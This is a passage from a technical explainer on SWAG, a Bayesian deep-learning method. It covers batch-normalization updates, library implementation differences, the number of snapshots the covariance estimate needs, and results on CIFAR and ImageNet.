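The pseudocode also sets the first column of the deviation matrix to (θ₁ − θ₀)/2, whereas the formula in the text gives zero. Under the pseudocode's convention, the worked example describes a network that started at (1, 0) and saved three snapshots. Anyone who reports a small T should say which convention their code follows.

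### Batch normalization after each draw

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each unit's activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. During training, these layers use the mean and standard deviation of the current minibatch, and they accumulate running statistics to use at prediction time. The running statistics fit the weights that SGD had during training, but a weight vector sampled from the SWAG Gaussian has no such statistics, because no data has been run through the network with those weights.

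Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight of 1.0, and the input has mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The normalization layer stores those two statistics. If a draw changes the weight to 1.2, the activations have mean 6 and standard deviation 1.2. Normalizing them with the old statistics gives values with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.2 instead of 0 and 1, so the next layer receives inputs distributed differently from those in training. This happens at every normalized layer, on top of the errors from earlier layers.

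After each draw of weights, SWAG runs training data through the network to recompute the batch normalization statistics, without computing gradients or changing the weights. Maddox and colleagues tested this update on two independently trained WideResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-100. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) was significantly worse without it, and they concluded that SWAG needs the update to work well. The mean θ_SWA also needs it, because SGD never visits the average of its own snapshots.

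For large training sets, recomputing the batch-normalization statistics for each draw can take more computation than the rest of the prediction step. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used a random 10 per cent of the training images for each draw, so 30 draws required the equivalent of three passes through the training set. The 4,866-weight regression network has no batch-normalization layers, so it doesn't need this step.

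### SWAG-Diagonal and the average of the snapshots' predictions

SWAG-Diagonal drops the deviation matrix and samples weights from N(θ_SWA, Σ_diag). It stores two extra copies of the model instead of K + 2, and it needs no factor of 1/2 because it counts each variance once. This loses the correlations between weights, which matter because predictions depend on combinations of weights. Suppose the two-weight network outputs the sum of its weights for one input and their difference for another.

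| Source of the weights | Correlation | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four snapshots (sample variance) | 0.50 | 4.67 | 2.00 |
| SWAG | 0.19 | 2.58 | 1.92 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Based on the snapshots, the sum is more than twice as uncertain as the difference. SWAG-Diagonal gives both the same variance. SWAG correctly gives the sum a larger variance than the difference, but its variance for the sum is only slightly larger than SWAG-Diagonal's.

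Another option is to skip the Gaussian and average the predictions of the saved snapshots. This keeps all the correlations between the snapshots' weights, and it needs no batch-normalization pass if each snapshot includes its own statistics. But it requires storing and running every snapshot, about 140 networks in the CIFAR experiments. SWAG with K = 20 stores the equivalent of 22 networks and can generate as many new weight vectors as needed.

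Maddox and colleagues compared all three on the CIFAR-100 test set. The table gives the mean NLL over three training runs.

| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-164 | WideResNet-28x10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the snapshots' predictions | 0.898 | 0.784 | 0.766 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 1.016 | 0.684 | 0.615 |
| SWAG | 0.948 | 0.660 | 0.608 |

Averaging the snapshots' predictions worked best for VGG-16 and clearly worst for the other two networks. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where averaging the predictions of many WideResNet snapshots gave a worse result (0.186) than a single network trained in the ordinary way (0.129). Individual snapshots from a high constant learning rate predict poorly, and averaging their predictions does not always make up for that. SWAG's weaker correlations may have helped, because independent changes to many weights partly cancel in a unit's output, so a SWAG draw may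 predict more like the mean network than a snapshot does.

Adding the deviation matrix clearly improved on SWAG-Diagonal for VGG-16, helped less for PreResNet-164 and barely helped for the WideResNet. On CIFAR-10, SWAG-Diagonal was slightly better for the WideResNet, at 0.108 against 0.112 for full SWAG.

### What library code divides by

The published pseudocode always divides the low-rank part by K − 1, where K is the maximum number of columns. This is correct only if the run saved at least K snapshots. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.methods.swag* also divides by K − 1, which is 19 by default, even if the matrix has only five columns. lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.swag* does the same, because it creates all K columns in advance and leaves the unused ones at zero. The PyTorch library YAMLE divides by the number of planned collection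 epochs minus one, which is wrong only when a run stops early.

With m saved columns, these libraries make the low-rank part (m − 1)/(K − 1) times as large as it should be. With five snapshots and K = 20, the factor is 4/19, or 0.21. If we include the diagonal part but ignore the running-mean loss, each weight's variance falls to about 61 per cent of its intended value, so its standard deviation is about 22 per cent too small. Two weights with a correlation of 0.8 in the snapshots would have a correlation of about 0.14 in the draws, compared with 0.4 for a correctly scaled SWAG. The draws are too narrow and come close to SWAG-Diagonal in shape. With TorchUncertainty's default K of 20, the correlation in the two-weight example drops from 0.19 to 0.05.

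purestochastic, a Keras library, avoids the error by dividing by the number of columns it has actually stored minus one, as SciRS2 does.

| Library | Divisor of the low-rank part | Half factor by default | Random numbers z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchUncertainty | maximum columns − 1 | no | new for each weight tensor |
| lightning-uq-box | maximum columns − 1 | yes | one set for the whole network |
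| YAMLE | planned snapshots − 1 | no | one set, in full-rank mode |
| purestochastic | stored columns − 1 | yes | new for each weight tensor |
| SciRS2 | stored columns − 1 | yes | one set for the whole network |

Without the half factor, a fully collected SWAG has twice the published variance, and a TorchUncertainty user has to set the scale to 0.5 to get the published formula. If the code draws a new z₂ for each weight tensor (the block of weights that belongs to one part of a layer), two weights in different tensors are uncorrelated in the draws, no matter how strongly they moved together during training.

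The libraries also differ in how they handle a run that saved only one snapshot. SciRS2 stops with an error, while purestochastic divides by zero, so the drawn weights are undefined. TorchUncertainty returns a result because it sets a minimum variance of 0.000001, which gives every weight a standard deviation of 0.001 around the snapshot, regardless of the data.

These floors are useful because the variance is a small difference between two much larger numbers. For a weight near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can make it negative. But a floor can also hide the fact that a weight barely moved. The one-weight run with 30 examples in the previous section had an end-of-epoch variance of about 0.000002, only twice TorchUncertainty's minimum.

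lightning-uq-box has a more serious problem in the way it starts its averages. Its stored mean begins as a copy of the trained weights, and the code then adds the first snapshot, which is identical to them, without dividing by two. The mean thus starts at twice the weights, and after T snapshots it is still too large by θ₀/T, or 5 per cent of each starting weight when T = 20. Since the mean of squares starts correctly from zero, the subtraction gives a negative variance for any weight whose standard deviation is less than about a third of its size, and the code replaces it with 10⁻³⁰. The next column of the deviation matrix, which the code measures from the doubled mean, is about as long as the weight vector itself. A long collection phase pushes that column out and shrinks the error in the mean, but a short one does neither.

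The documentation doesn't always match the code. The lightning-uq-box tutorial *Stochastic Weight Averaging* divides the low-rank part by the number of averaged snapshots, not by the maximum number of columns minus one. TorchUncertainty's *SWAG* reference page lists defaults of 0 for the maximum number of columns and 10⁻³⁰ for the smallest variance, but the function uses 20 and 10⁻⁶.

Default settings vary just as widely. TorchUncertainty keeps 20 columns and makes 16 draws, while purestochastic keeps 10 and makes 5. Fortuna, a library from Amazon Web Services, keeps 5 columns and requires at least 2. YAMLE's command-line defaults turn off the low-rank part, which gives SWAG-Diagonal, and make a single draw (S = 1).

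TorchUncertainty has a function that recomputes the batch-normalization statistics for every stored draw, but the user has to call it. lightning-uq-box loads each new weight vector and predicts with the old statistics, so on a network with batch-normalization layers, its users would have to add a pass over the training data to get the method that Maddox and colleagues tested.

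## How many snapshots the covariance estimate needs

SWAG can fit a Gaussian to two snapshots, but the fit would be nearly useless. A usable fit needs nonzero variance estimates that are neither too noisy nor much too low, and it must capture enough of the directions in which the weights can move. The calculations below first treat the snapshots as independent draws from one Gaussian. Real snapshots come from a single training run and are correlated, so SWAG needs more of them than these calculations suggest.

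### Two snapshots, and the noise in a variance

A single snapshot equals its own mean, so the diagonal and low-rank parts of the covariance are both zero and SWAG reduces to one network. With two snapshots, each weight's variance is (θ₂ − θ₁)²/4 in both parts, and the low-rank part varies the weights only along the line through the two snapshots. Two is the minimum, and Zhan and colleagues count a run that collects fewer as failed.

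With more snapshots the variances become less noisy. If a weight's T snapshots are independent Gaussian draws with variance σ², and s² is the usual sample variance with divisor T − 1, then (T − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is T − 1 and its variance 2(T − 1), so the relative error of s² is

√(2(T − 1)) / (T − 1) = √(2/(T − 1))

If the snapshots are independent Gaussian samples, the standard error of the variance estimate, as a fraction of the true variance, is 1.41 with T = 2 snapshots, 0.71 with 5, 0.32 with 20 and 0.12 with 140. With two snapshots, there is a one-in-four chance that the estimate is less than a tenth of the true variance. In 95 per cent of runs, the estimated standard deviation is between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true one with five snapshots, and between 0.68 and 1.31 times the true one with 20.

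In the diagonal part, the estimation errors average out over the network's thousands of weights. Suppose a prediction depends equally on all 4,866 weights of the small regression network, and the weights vary independently. The diagonal part then adds up 4,866 separate variance estimates, and at T = 5 the relative error of the sum is 0.71/√4,866, or about 0.01.

The low-rank part does not get this benefit. For a prediction that changes linearly with the weights, using the low-rank part amounts to computing the prediction with each of the K stored snapshots and taking the variance of the K results. The relative error of that variance is 0.71 at K = 5, however many weights the network has. Since SWAG averages the two parts, the relative error in the prediction's variance is about 0.35 at K = 5 and 0.16 at K = 20.

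### Why few snapshots give too small a variance

SWAG's formulas also underestimate the variance on average. The diagonal part divides the sum of squared deviations from the final mean by T, not T − 1, so its expected value is σ²(T − 1)/T.

For the low-rank part, take the case K = T, in which every deviation is still in the matrix. Column i is the snapshot minus the mean of the first i snapshots:

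θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ = (1 − 1/i)θᵢ − (1/i)(θ₁ + … + θᵢ₋₁)

The terms are independent, so their variances add:

σ²[(1 − 1/i)² + (i − 1)/i²] = σ²(1 − 1/i)

Summing over all T columns gives σ²(T − H_T), where H_T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T. SWAG divides this sum by K − 1 = T − 1, so the low-rank estimate of a weight's variance has expected value σ²(T − H_T)/(T − 1). The variance of a weight in SWAG's Gaussian is the average of the diagonal and low-rank estimates. The covariance between two different weights is half the low-rank estimate, because the diagonal part doesn't contribute to it.

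| T = K | Relative error | Diagonal part | Low-rank part | SWAG's variance | SWAG's covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| 140 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The last four columns give expected values as a fraction of the true values. At T = 20 the variance is 9 per cent too small on average, which matters less than the 32 per cent noise. At T = 5 the underestimate adds to the noise, and the standard deviation is on average about 14 per cent too small before any noise.

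When the run is much longer than K, the bias changes sign. With T = 140 and K = 20, the columns come from snapshots 121 to 140, whose running means are already accurate. The columns' variances add up to about 19.85σ², and dividing by 19 gives a low-rank part of 1.04σ², which makes SWAG's total variance 2 per cent too large. With a long run and K = 5, the low-rank part would be up to 25 per cent too large, because the formula divides by K − 1 to correct for a loss of variance that barely occurs in a long run.

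This bias is easy to remove by dividing by T − H_T instead of T − 1 when K = T, or by subtracting a better mean. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean of the last K snapshots, which makes K − 1 the right divisor. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the mean of the whole collection phase. Neither choice reduces the noise or undoes SWAG's halving of each covariance.

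### Twenty directions out of 4,866

With K = 20, the low-rank part can represent correlated movement along at most 20 directions in the small regression network's 4,866-dimensional weight space. If T is also 20, the first column is zero, which leaves at most 19 directions.

The simplest test case is a true covariance equal to the identity matrix, where every weight has variance 1 and none are correlated. Each column of the deviation matrix is then a random vector of 4,866 numbers with a squared length of about 4,866. The inner product of two columns is typically about 70 in size, so they are almost perpendicular. The low-rank part therefore spreads a total variance of about 4,866 roughly evenly over 20 principal axes. Each axis gets about d/K = 243, or 256 with SWAG's divisor of K − 1. The variance in the other 4,846 directions is exactly zero.

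The low-rank part alone therefore overstates the variance 243-fold in a few directions picked by chance and allows no movement in the others. The diagonal part corrects the second error because it has a variance of about 1 in every direction. Averaging the two parts gives SWAG a variance of about 0.5 in the 4,846 neglected directions and about 122 in the 20 stored ones. Its standard deviation is 0.71 times the true value in the first group and 11 times the true value in the second. The total variance is right, and so, on average, is the variance of a prediction whose direction is unrelated to the stored columns. But half of a SWAG draw's squared distance from the mean comes from 20 directions that have no special meaning.

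A real posterior is not this uniform, and a low-rank estimate works much better when a few directions dominate. Suppose one direction has variance v and all others have variance 1. The best combination of K columns contains a component of squared length vK along the true direction and noise of squared length d, so the share of its squared length that points the right way is about

v / (v + d/K)

With K = 20, this is 0.80 for v = 1,000 but only 0.29 for v = 100. Raising K to 140 lowers d/K from 243 to 35 and raises the value for v = 100 to 0.74. For a ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, d/K at K = 20 is 1.25 million, so 20 snapshots can locate a direction only if its variance is far larger than the variance in other directions.

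No number of snapshots would be enough to estimate the variance in some directions. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) considers linear dependencies in the training data, such as a corner pixel that is black in every image. The loss does not depend on the weights attached to that pixel, so the data give them no gradient and no gradient noise. Only weight decay changes them, shrinking them smoothly towards zero. SWAG would probably give them almost no variance, but the posterior in those directions is as wide as the prior, because the data contain no information about them. The prior's standard deviation is 0.2 with 50,000 training examples and a weight decay of 0.0005.

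### Two hundred snapshots that are worth three

In the one-weight model, each SGD step keeps a fraction 1 − ηh of the weight's deviation from the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.04 and a curvature of 0.25, that fraction is 0.99. Two snapshots m steps apart then have a correlation of r = 0.99ᵐ. A long series of T such snapshots determines the mean as precisely as

T(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones would.

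With 500 training examples and minibatches of 10, an epoch has 50 steps. If snapshots are saved once per epoch, r is 0.61, and 200 snapshots are equivalent to about 49 independent ones for estimating a mean. With 30 training examples, an epoch has three steps, r is 0.97, and the 200 snapshots are equivalent to about 3. For estimating a variance, r² replaces r in the formula, so the 200 snapshots are equivalent to about 93 and 6 independent ones in the two cases, which gives relative errors of 0.15 and 0.58.

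Correlation between snapshots also biases the diagonal part of the covariance estimate downward. The diagonal part measures only the snapshots' spread around their own mean, which may be some way from the minimum. Its expected value is 98 per cent of the true variance for the larger dataset and 72 per cent for the smaller one.

The low-rank part is affected more because it contains only the last K snapshots. At three steps per epoch, 20 snapshots span 60 steps, and the weights barely move in that time. If every direction has the same correlation of 0.99 between consecutive steps, about four fifths of the low-rank variance lies along a single direction, from the running mean to the weights' final position. The 20 columns are then nearly identical, so they take up the memory of 20 directions but describe little more than one. At 50 steps per epoch, the leading direction holds only about a fifth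 of the variance.

The correlation between snapshots depends on the direction in weight space. The two-weight loss discussed earlier has a curvature of 4 in its steepest direction and 0.2 in its flattest. At a learning rate of 0.04, each step multiplies a deviation from the minimum by 0.84 in the steep direction and 0.992 in the flat one. Two hundred snapshots taken three steps apart therefore carry about as much information as 51 independent ones in the steep direction and 2.4 in the flat one. The posterior is widest in the flat direction, so the snapshots give the least information about the direction with the most uncertainty.

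These numbers assume that SGD draws examples independently. With shuffling, end-of-epoch snapshots vary even less.

### Why saving more often does not help

One way to get more snapshots is to save several per epoch. The table shows the effect of doing this when each step keeps 0.99 of the deviation.

| Steps in the collection phase | Steps between snapshots | T | Independent snapshots they are worth | Diagonal part, share of the true variance |
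|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 49 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 600 | 3 | 200 | 3 | 0.72 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 3 | 0.72 |
| 60 | 3 | 20 | about 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | about 1 | 0.03 |

Tripling T from 200 to 600 within the same 600 steps adds almost no information, because the new snapshots lie between old ones that were already close together. About 199 steps yield one independent snapshot, however often the program saves. Saving more often can even make the low-rank part worse, because with K fixed at 20, saving at every step makes the deviation matrix cover the last 20 steps instead of the last 60.

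Theoretical papers give the same condition in other terms. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) derives that snapshots near a strict local minimum are approximately independent draws from a limiting Gaussian only if they are well separated in time. *On the Utility of Equal Batch Sizes for Inference in Stochastic Gradient* (2023) states that two iterates are nearly uncorrelated when the learning rates of the steps between them have a large enough sum. In the example above, the learning rates of 50 steps add up to 2. Multiplying this sum by the curvature of 0.25 gives 0.5, so the correlation is e^−0.5, or 0.61, as found before.

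A longer collection phase helps, but on a small training set it has to be very long. With 30 training examples and minibatches of 10, getting the equivalent of 49 independent snapshots would take about 9,800 steps, or 3,300 epochs. Saving one snapshot every 50 steps would be enough.

Raising the learning rate also shortens the correlation. At twice the rate, each step keeps 0.98 of the weights' deviation from their mean, and the same 600 steps give the equivalent of about six independent snapshots instead of three. But the variance of the scatter roughly doubles, so SWAG would estimate a different Gaussian more precisely. Halving the minibatch size has a similar drawback, because it doubles the gradient noise as well as the number of steps per epoch.

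### Batch means

A batch-means estimator, a standard statistical tool for correlated series, cuts the series into consecutive stretches called batches, averages each one, and treats the averages as the sample. These batches are stretches of iterates, not minibatches. If they are much longer than the correlation lasts, their averages are nearly independent.

Chen and colleagues adapted the method to SGD with a shrinking learning rate. They discard the first stretch, because its iterates are still far from the optimum, and make later stretches longer, because smaller steps make the correlation last longer. *On the Utility of Equal Batch Sizes for Inference in Stochastic Gradient* proposes stretches of equal length. *Refining Covariance Matrix Estimation in Stochastic Gradient Descent Through Bias Reduction* (2026) adds a correction for the remaining bias. It also explains that the plain sample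 covariance is far too small because the iterates are so strongly correlated.

Dividing the sample variance by the number of snapshots, T, as if they were independent, underestimates the uncertainty of the averaged weights, which differs from the scatter of single snapshots. For the 200 snapshots from 30 examples, this gives 0.0036σ², but the variance of the mean is about 0.28σ², or 77 times as large.

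The one-weight model shows what a batch-means version of SWAG would estimate. The scatter of single snapshots has variance V = ηc/(Bh(2 − ηh)). Correlation multiplies the long-run variance by (1 + r)/(1 − r), which for consecutive steps equals (2 − ηh)/(ηh). The product is

c/(Bh²)

This is the sandwich covariance for a single weight, before dividing by the n/B steps in one pass through the data. The learning rate cancels, so in theory batch means would remove the arbitrary scale of SWAG's covariance.

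Having too few independent snapshots may also be one reason why Maddox and colleagues saw no improvement from such estimators. Each stretch has to be longer than the correlation time, so a run has no more usable stretches than independent snapshots. A run of 600 steps at 0.99 has about three, and a variance computed from three averages has a relative error of 1. A large network also has directions much flatter than this one, in which even a long run would have very few usable stretches.

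### When the leading directions show drift

The largest axes of the SWAG covariance can be large for a reason unrelated to the posterior, even though they look like the most informative part of the fit. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied a high-dimensional random walk whose steps were independent and had no preferred direction. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance in a set of points, and proved that in a long walk the k-th component still holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore holds 61 per cent, the first two 76 per cent and the first 12 95 per cent.

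A collection phase on a perfectly flat loss would therefore produce a deviation matrix with a few dominant directions, even though every direction was equally uncertain. These dominant directions would differ from one walk to the next. If the walk also has a constant drift, the first principal component of a long run is the direction of the drift, and the remaining components look like those of a random walk without drift.

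The estimated width is as unreliable as the direction because it can grow with the number of snapshots. If the weights take independent steps of variance s² between snapshots, the diagonal part of the covariance has an expected value of s²(T² − 1)/(6T) for T snapshots, which is 3.3s² for 20 snapshots and 23.3s² for 140. Ignashin and colleagues predicted this growth for nearly flat directions.

Curvature eventually stops the weights from moving like a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that a process that starts at the minimum and keeps 1 − α of its deviation at each step behaves like a random walk for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, which is 50 steps for α = 0.01. After that it stays at a roughly constant distance from the minimum. When curvatures differ, the flattest directions are still in the random-walk phase long after the steep ones have settled, and they come to dominate the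 leading components even if there are few of them. So even if the weights had not settled, SWAG's variance would be largest along the flattest axes, as it was in the plots by Maddox and colleagues.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the theory with two trained models. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 had settled by the middle of training, apart from its first component. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps, they recorded the weights at every step in three windows of 1,500 steps and projected them onto 30,000 random directions to make the computation feasible. The variances looked like those of a random walk with a large drift. The drift component was strongest in the last window, when the learning rate was constant, as it is in a SWAG collection phase. That window was only slightly longer than one epoch, so it gives little evidence about whether the weights settle over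 140 epochs.

Other evidence suggests that the weights keep moving. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) resumed training networks whose performance had already converged. Their weights kept moving at an almost constant speed per step, including in models without normalization layers. The weights' distance from the starting point grew in a way that indicated anomalous diffusion, in which distance grows at a different rate than in an ordinary random walk.

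A user can check for this by tracking the snapshots' position along SWAG's leading axis. On a random walk, the position along the first principal component follows half a cosine wave, so the weights move from one end to the other without turning back. In a settled process, they cross the mean many times. If the position rises or falls steadily through the collection phase, the axis mostly reflects the direction the weights were moving.

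### What the experiments on T and K measured

Maddox and colleagues tested how the rank affects accuracy on a PreResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100. They collected one snapshot per epoch after epoch 160 and measured the accuracy of a 30-draw average at different epochs. One version kept up to 140 columns and another kept 20. Rank 20 matched the accuracy of the SWA solution throughout training, and both versions were more accurate than averages of the snapshots' own predictions. In the 140-column version, the rank K grew with the number of snapshots T, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

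The SWAG paper has less evidence for its other choices of T and K. On ImageNet it used 40 snapshots, taken a quarter of an epoch apart. If they were independent, the relative error of each variance estimate would be 0.23. With minibatches of 256, a quarter of an epoch is about 1,250 steps, which is enough to make neighbouring snapshots nearly independent in a direction where the correlation between consecutive steps is 0.99. Where that correlation is 0.9999, neighbouring snapshots still have a correlation of 0.88, and the 40 snapshots are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones.

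The language-model experiments used K = 10 and a collection phase of 100 epochs, after 500 epochs of ordinary training. SWAG had a lower test perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per word) than SWA, at 56.26 against 56.7 on Penn Treebank and 64.1 against 65.0 on WikiText-2. These are reductions of about 0.008 and 0.014 in NLL per word. If the program stored deviations as often as it updated the mean, after every minibatch, the ten columns covered only the last ten steps of the 100 epochs.

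Li, Ouermi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories*, varied both settings in a network that predicts the paths of particles in a flow, using a large training set of 131,072 trajectories. They saved a snapshot at every step, used 1,000 steps as their standard, and tried 10, 50 and 100. Too short a run gave predictions with no visible uncertainty, which fits the calculation above, in which ten consecutive steps capture 3 per cent of the variance. If consecutive snapshots had a correlation of 0.99, even their standard run would be worth about five independent snapshots.

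They found the effect of the rank "not straightforward" and recommended starting with 100. Large ranks were still fast to compute, since going from rank 10 to rank 1,000 raised the SWAG training time from 13 to 29 seconds and the time for 50 draws from 0.03 to 0.7 seconds. They judged the results by looking at the plotted paths, so the experiment doesn't show whether the widths were correct or only plausible. They also considered the uncertainty reasonable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, which hardly moves the weights in 1,000 steps, so readers should be cautious about such judgements. Rounding in the variance calculation is a possible cause of that uncertainty, since in 32-bit arithmetic it alone can produce a standard deviation of about 0.0002 times the weight.

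Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues fitted SWAG to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, enlarged the covariance by a tuned factor, and used the Gaussian as the prior for training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Performance rose sharply as the rank increased from zero, then levelled off at a fairly low rank, which was higher for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. The rank K equalled the number of snapshots T, so here too the two changed together.

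A re-test weakens this evidence. In *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) found that the released code had multiplied the stored deviations by the tuned factor instead of by its square root. A factor of 10 therefore enlarged the diagonal part 10 times and the low-rank part 100 times, so some of the apparent benefit of a higher rank may have come from the extra variance. After correcting the code, they compared the SWAG covariance, at rank 5, with a prior that had the same mean but gave every weight equal variance. The simpler prior was competitive across five datasets. The comparison used the accuracy of single networks at the peak of the posterior, so the result concerns how much the covariance helps training and does not show whether rank 5 describes the uncertainty well.

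### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

Accuracy depends only on which class receives the highest averaged probability. If the SWA network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and the SWAG average gives it 0.60, both predictions count as correct. SWA is a Gaussian with zero covariance, so when the rank-20 fit matches SWA's accuracy, it matches a model with no weight uncertainty. The experiment shows that sampling from the Gaussian does not reduce accuracy, but a covariance ten times too small would very likely have given the same result.

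Measures of probability tell the models apart where accuracy does not. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues report the following.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | 82.40 | 0.668 | 0.068 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 82.40 | 0.615 | 0.032 |
| SWAG | 82.23 | 0.608 | 0.011 |

Full SWAG would rank last by accuracy. Even NLL determines the covariance only loosely. On the same network, Maddox and colleagues multiplied the covariance by different factors, and 0.25 and 0.5 gave the best NLL, although the variance at 0.5 is twice that at 0.25.

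A better-determined covariance does not always improve predictions. Jordahn and colleagues used T = K = 100 for most of their networks and tuned the collection learning rate on validation data. In ensembles of SWAG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they multiplied every covariance by a factor between 0.001 and 1. Shrinking the covariances improved the test likelihood in every case except the ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10. In several comparisons, ensembles of SWA networks, which use only the mean, beat ensembles of SWAG networks. They concluded that part of SWAG's gain in large ensembles may come from its better mean. If a study compares SWAG only with an ordinary network, readers could mistake a gain from the mean for evidence of a good covariance.

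A more direct test is to run the saved snapshots on a test input and compare the variance of the prediction over the first half of the collection phase with the variance over the second half. With 140 independent snapshots, the two variances would differ by a factor of more than 1.6 only about once in 20 times. Larger differences on many inputs would point to drift or to strong correlation between snapshots. The correlation between successive snapshots' predictions also gives r, and therefore the number of independent snapshots the run is equivalent to for that prediction.

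## Uncertainty quality when training data are plentiful

SWAG became known for its results on training sets of 50,000 examples or more. A single network already predicts well with that much data, so sampling from the Gaussian is worthwhile only if it improves the predicted probabilities enough to justify running the network S times.

### The 2019 image benchmarks

Maddox and colleagues tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the settings given earlier (300 epochs, about 140 snapshots, 30 draws) and ran each experiment three times. They report no spread between runs for ImageNet, so each of those results probably comes from a single run.

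The SWAG paper compares SWAG with SGD, SWA and several methods for reducing overconfidence. The simplest of these methods is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a constant fitted to validation data. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the ranking of the classes. The table gives results for WideResNet-28x10 on CIFAR-100, for the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, a different image collection, and for ResNet-152 on ImageNet.

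| Method | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | STL-10 NLL | STL-10 ECE | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.796 | 0.048 | 1.131 | 0.156 | 0.872 | 0.048 |
| SWA | 0.668 | 0.068 | 1.005 | 0.141 | 0.868 | 0.061 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.613 | 0.022 | 0.971 | 0.137 | 0.823 | 0.018 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 0.615 | 0.032 | 0.934 | 0.124 | 0.858 | 0.057 |
| SWAG | 0.608 | 0.011 | 0.871 | 0.102 | 0.821 | 0.028 |

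On CIFAR-100, SGD's NLL of 0.796 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 0.45 for the correct class, compared with 0.51 for SWA and 0.54 for SWAG. About two thirds of SWAG's gain over SGD comes from averaging the snapshots, and the rest comes from sampling weights around that average. The sampling matters more for calibration. SWA had a worse ECE than SGD, while SWAG's ECE was a sixth of SWA's.

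On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, temperature scaling achieved nearly the same NLL as SWAG while running the network only once per prediction. But it needs validation data, and the constant it learns from them may not suit other data. For example, when Maddox and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 classifiers to STL-10 without retraining them, temperature scaling lowered SWA's ECE only from 0.141 to 0.137. SWAG's ECE was 0.102, which is better but still poor. Some of the error was unavoidable because the evaluation included STL-10's monkey class, which CIFAR-10 lacks.

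SWAG had the lowest NLL in only three of the six CIFAR comparisons. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 it came fifth, at 0.112, behind SWA with temperature scaling (0.106), plain SWA, SWAG-Diagonal and SWA with dropout, which randomly switches off units at prediction time. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, SWAG was marginally behind stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to the SGD steps so that the resulting weights are samples from the posterior. Averaging the predictions of the saved snapshots did better than both.

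SWAG had the lowest ECE in two of the six cases. For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, it had the lowest NLL of any method in the main comparison, but its ECE was 0.059, compared with 0.016 for a Laplace approximation and 0.024 for SWAG-Diagonal.

Maddox and colleagues also trained a WideResNet on five CIFAR-10 classes and measured how much the distribution of its predictive entropy (a measure of how spread out the class probabilities are) differed between those classes and the five it had never seen. Larger differences make unfamiliar images easier to spot. SWAG scored 3.31, ordinary SGD 3.14, dropout 3.04 and SWA 1.68. They name SWAG and dropout as the best methods, although SGD beat dropout in their own figures. Without error bars, SWAG's lead of 0.17 over SGD is weak evidence that it works better.

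### How many weight vectors to draw

For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, SWAG needed about three draws to match SWA's NLL, and its accuracy stabilized at about 30 draws. A single draw predicts worse than the mean network because it randomly moves every weight away from a good solution. Averaging the predictions of several draws makes up for this, and averaging more improves on the mean network.

A short calculation shows why a few draws go so far. Suppose the probability of the correct class averages p over all possible draws and has standard deviation σ. A second-order expansion of the logarithm gives the expected NLL of an average over S draws:

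−log p + σ²/(2Sp²)

The second term is the extra loss from using only S draws, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/S. With p = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, it is about 0.014 for three draws and 0.0014 for 30. The difference between SWAG and SWA on this network was 0.06, so 30 draws are ample for such an image. For a harder image, with p = 0.2 and the same σ, the term is still 0.017 at 30 draws.

Jordahn and colleagues found that, for ensembles of 20 networks, the likelihood had stopped improving by 200 draws, or ten per network. Taking the same number of draws from each network was marginally better than leaving the split to chance.

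Prediction intervals need more draws than averages do. S draws divide the number line into S + 1 segments, including the two open ends, and if the forecast is calibrated, the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of them. The range from the smallest draw to the largest then contains a share (S − 1)/(S + 1) of outcomes. A 90 per cent interval built this way needs at least 19 draws, and a 95 per cent interval needs at least 39.

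### How wide to make the Gaussian

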